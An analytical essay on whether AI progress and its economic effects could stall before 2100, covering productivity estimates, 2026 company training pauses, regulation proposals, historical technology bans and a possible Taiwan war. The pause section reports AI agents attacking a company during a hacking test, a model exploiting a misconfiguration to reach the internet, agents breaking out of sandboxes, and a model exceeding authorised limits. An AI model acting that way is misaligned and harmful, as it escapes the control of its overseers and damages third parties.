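*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses nearly the same method and gets 20%. It drops the 23% filter for profitability, which multiplies the result by more than four. It also replaces Acemoglu's 27% saving with an average productivity boost of 175%, extrapolated from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers. This change multiplies the result by another 6.5.

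The second change exaggerates the gain. A worker whose output rises by 175% produces 2.75 times as much in the same time, so the labour cost of each unit falls by 64% (1 − 1/2.75). A cost can't fall by 175%. The table shows the effect of correcting this.

| Assumptions | Profitable share of exposed tasks | Saving in labour cost | Gain over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, before his adjustment for hard tasks | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
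| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 100% | 175% | 20% |
| The same, with the boost converted to a saving | 100% | 64% | 7% |
| The same, with Acemoglu's profitability filter | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |

Several of Acemoglu's assumptions are out of date. The 19.9% comes from a study of whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that people and GPT-4 made those judgements when the best models could complete software tasks of only a few minutes. By 2026 models could complete many that take a working day. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a company often had to build a separate system for each use, while one language model can serve thousands of uses. The 27% saving comes from the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

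Acemoglu's caution about hard tasks has held up better. OpenAI's own agents still failed at many short research assignments in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. Acemoglu thought huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubted was near.

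Anthropic's estimate is far higher, at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. The company based it on records of how people use Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Such records show real use, but people choose to use AI for the tasks where it helps most, and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels. His method does ignore any gains from AI speeding up scientific research. But this omission matters less than it seems for AI that has stopped improving, because by the earlier calculation, even a permanent doubling of research effort improves technology only 1.9-fold in a century instead of 1.6-fold.

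The high estimates also matter less over a century than over a decade. An extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years raises productivity by about 20%, the same as the uncorrected figure in the table. Ordinary growth of 2% a year does that in just over nine years. If the gains stopped once companies had fully adopted today's AI, they would not be enough to make a mediocre century remarkable.

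### What firms report in 2026

Imas describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported that it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The US Census Bureau's survey, which includes many more small firms, gives a much lower rate of use. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that this rate had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. That month, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit had not grown from 37%.

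These surveys also count very different things as AI. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compare the term to the word "vehicle" in a language that has no separate words for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. A firm that translates emails with a chatbot and one that has rebuilt a department around agents both count as users.

Studies of actual results disagree too. Imas cites a study of 12,000 European firms, which estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in firms that spent money on training. But a study of 25,000 Danish workers found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Some workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. They may have spent that time on other tasks or on checking the AI's work, or worked less hard.

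In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the gains were finally visible in national statistics. He estimated that American productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its ten-year average. He also co-founded an AI consulting firm (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). But the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation (Fortune, 2026). Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had also been sceptical, came round to Brynjolfsson's view in March.

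Later figures weaken the case. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the November data, puts revised productivity growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1%. Growth slowed while AI use was spreading. AI may have kept it from slowing further, but these figures can't show that.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow results of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing products, and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Hospitals and banks have to test new systems carefully because mistakes can do serious harm, and a better model does little to shorten that testing. Similarly, *The Jagged Global Economy* cites research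 which found that people in several occupations use AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory do.

Their view is compatible with a remarkable century and gives little support to the claim that AI will never change much. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, and a delay of 30 or 40 years would still leave several decades of large effects before 2100. But their comparison with electricity assumes that AI keeps improving as it spreads, as electric motors did for decades after the first power stations opened.

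### Would a stall be enough?

If AI stayed at its 2026 level until 2100, adopting it would probably raise productivity by between 1% and 20%. The rest of the century's growth would have to come from other technologies, even as each advance required more researchers and, eventually, fewer people were available. Estimates by MacAskill and Samotsvety of the chance of stagnation in such a century range from 26% to 52%. The chance of mediocrity must be higher, because a century of growth at the pace of recent decades would be mediocre without being stagnant. Mediocrity would still not be certain, because very cheap energy or a breakthrough in biology could transform the economy without better AI.

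A stall of 10 or 20 years would matter far less. Companies would spend that time adopting existing AI, and if progress then resumed, about half a century would remain for further gains.

Continued progress in AI, on the other hand, does not guarantee a remarkable century. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites recent work by Charles Jones on "weak links", steps that hold back the whole economy even after AI has automated much of the rest. Consider an extreme case in which the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. AI does a share s of it for nothing, and people move to the remaining work but get no better at it. Output then multiplies by at most:

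1 / (1 − s)

If AI did half of all work, output would only double, which equals growth of 0.7% a year for a century. The next table shows what share of work AI would have to do to match the growth rates at the start of this section.

| Equivalent yearly growth for a century | Output multiplies by | Share of all work that AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 39% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 63% |
| 2% | 7.2 | 86% |

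Real economies are more flexible. Customers can switch to whatever has become cheap, and AI could also make people better at the work that remains. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The formula also sets no limit once AI and robots can do everything. So the century could be mediocre even with AI still improving, if AI could not do a large part of all work, such as nursing, building and cleaning, until near the century's end.

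## Could governments, companies or a war stop progress?

AI progress could also stall because people decide to stop it, or because a war cuts off the supply of chips. In 2026 the leading companies showed that they could pause parts of their training for a few weeks. A stall of decades would require the United States and China to ban AI development jointly and keep the ban in place. A war over Taiwan would probably slow progress for years, not decades.

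### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. The company released GPT-6 Astra six days later.

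The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models when they had access to tools. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops (Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in Norwegian).

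OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Other releases went ahead, and in early December OpenAI was widening access to Astra and another model, Sol 6.2, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

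Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued.

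Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

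These pauses were too short to show up in measurements of progress. The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, so a complete halt of 11 days would set it back by about half a point, and one of six weeks by less than two. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that. Even a two-week halt every three months would slow progress by only about 15%.

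The new safeguards have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. But a company whose compute quadruples every year would add enough to cover that in about seven weeks.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown rather than start one immediately, as thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

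Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which models improve, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

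In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves out China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei has not said whether he would favour a pause that included everybody.

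The November essay proposes a law under which regulators could block training or release if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. The law would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

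The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI starts improving itself, six more generations of Claude will bring it to the level he fears. The 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei hopes to gain. These are upper limits because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

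### What stands in the way

A company that stops alone soon loses its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped, the world's best model might therefore stay the same for 6 to 12 months, until a Chinese one overtook it. It could take longer, since catching up is easier than leading, and thezvi doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier far on their own.

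Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It has since delayed training anyway, so short pauses are still possible without a pledge. But shareholders can now influence such decisions too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, and its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

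Companies can't easily agree to stop together, because competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

The American government has so far refused to force a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The accord he signed that month with six technology companies covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about advanced AI, but neither promised to slow down.

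This could change. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. But existing laws are far from halting progress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates how developers manage risks but does not cap what models can do. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

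### Technologies that people have restrained

People have held back promising technologies before, with very different results.

| Technology | Restraint | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different species | Scientists stopped some experiments in 1974 | They agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed |
| Making viruses more dangerous for research | The United States stopped funding some studies in 2014 | Funding became available again in 2017 |
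| Biological weapons | An international treaty banned them from 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| Nuclear power | Austria, Italy and Germany gave it up | France and China kept building reactors |
| Supersonic airliners | The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | None has carried passengers since 2003, and Trump ordered an end to the ban in 2025 |
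| Human cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | Nobody has shown that they cloned a person |

Only the last two were worldwide halts that lasted for decades. Two out of six is not a reliable base rate, because the list consists of well-known cases of restraint and omits the far larger number of technologies that nobody seriously tried to stop.

Restraint lasted for technologies that offered little benefit, such as human cloning and supersonic airliners. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and a cloned child would have faced grave medical risks. Infertile couples had other treatments, and armies had no need for clones. Ordinary jets flew to the same places as Concorde for less money, and no government had a strong reason to keep developing supersonic airliners at a loss.

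Nuclear power was more useful, so it continued wherever governments wanted it. But national halts and rising costs held back its growth worldwide, and reactors produced only about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006, although total demand had grown substantially. A technology can therefore stagnate without a global ban if enough rich countries make it slow and expensive to build.

AI is much more tempting than cloning or supersonic flight. It already earns tens of billions of dollars a year and has obvious military uses, as biological weapons seemed to. But cheating would be harder to hide than it was for the Soviet biologists, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 for Astra. Only a few factories make such chips, and a data centre that uses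 as much power as a city is visible from space. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their long-range missiles from 1972 partly because they could count each other's launchers by satellite.

### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop AI progress, which governments have refused to do. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. In 2021 the consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest. In 2024 they forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032, while the United States' share would rise to 28%.

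A long Chinese blockade could shut down Taiwan's chip factories without any bombing. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, which generates almost half its electricity. An invader probably couldn't keep the factories running, since they depend on foreign machines, software and materials.

BCG and the industry association calculated that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to build enough factories to replace all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking, not only its most advanced plants. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to mass production, with help from Taiwanese engineers. Rebuilding could take longer after a war, because many of the people who know how to run such factories might be dead or trapped in Taiwan.

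AI developers would keep the chips they already had, but if the supply of new ones fell by 90%, as in the worst financial bust considered earlier, their computing power would hardly grow. Better methods alone might then sustain roughly 40% of the earlier pace. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would then double every ten months, or 6 times in five years instead of 15.

This would be a severe slowdown but not a stall. It would be closer to a stall if better methods depend on experiments with ever more compute, or if armies took over the data centres. A broader economic collapse would also slow progress. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output. But governments at war might spend far more on AI, as they did on radar and atomic energy in the 1940s.

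A war would have to destroy industry in several large countries at once to hold AI back for decades. A nuclear war between the United States and China might do that and slow technology for the rest of the century, but it would also do worse harm.

### How a pause could become a stall

A pause of a year or two does little to support the forecast of a mediocre century. Hobbs and colleagues calculated that human-level AI would arrive in 2037 if the trend continued unbroken. On that estimate, a two-year pause would delay it to 2039. A halt from 2027 to 2050 would have to last through six American presidential elections and at least one change of leader in China.

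It would also have to cover research and chips as well as large training runs. Suppose that governments ban training runs that cost $1 billion today. If methods become three times as efficient each year and chips 30% more cost-effective, a run that achieves the same result ten years later costs:

$1 billion ÷ (3 × 1.3)^10 ≈ $1,200

Inspectors could not find every project of that size. The estimate assumes that research continues as before, which a ban on large experiments would probably prevent. Even if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year and chips did not improve at all, though, the cost would still fall to about $17 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A long halt would therefore need rules that became stricter every year.

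A lasting halt might also come about without anyone planning it. A law like the one Amodei proposes would let regulators block a model until its developer showed it was safe. If nobody found a way to show this for very capable models, a temporary block could last indefinitely. Orders for American nuclear reactors similarly dried up under stricter safety rules and rising costs, although no national law banned new reactors.

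China would need to impose an equally strict rule, and people in both countries would have to give up the medicines and income that better AI might bring. A disaster could persuade them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of uncontrolled agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But a disaster might not persuade every government. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, Italy closed its reactors, while neighboring France kept building new ones.
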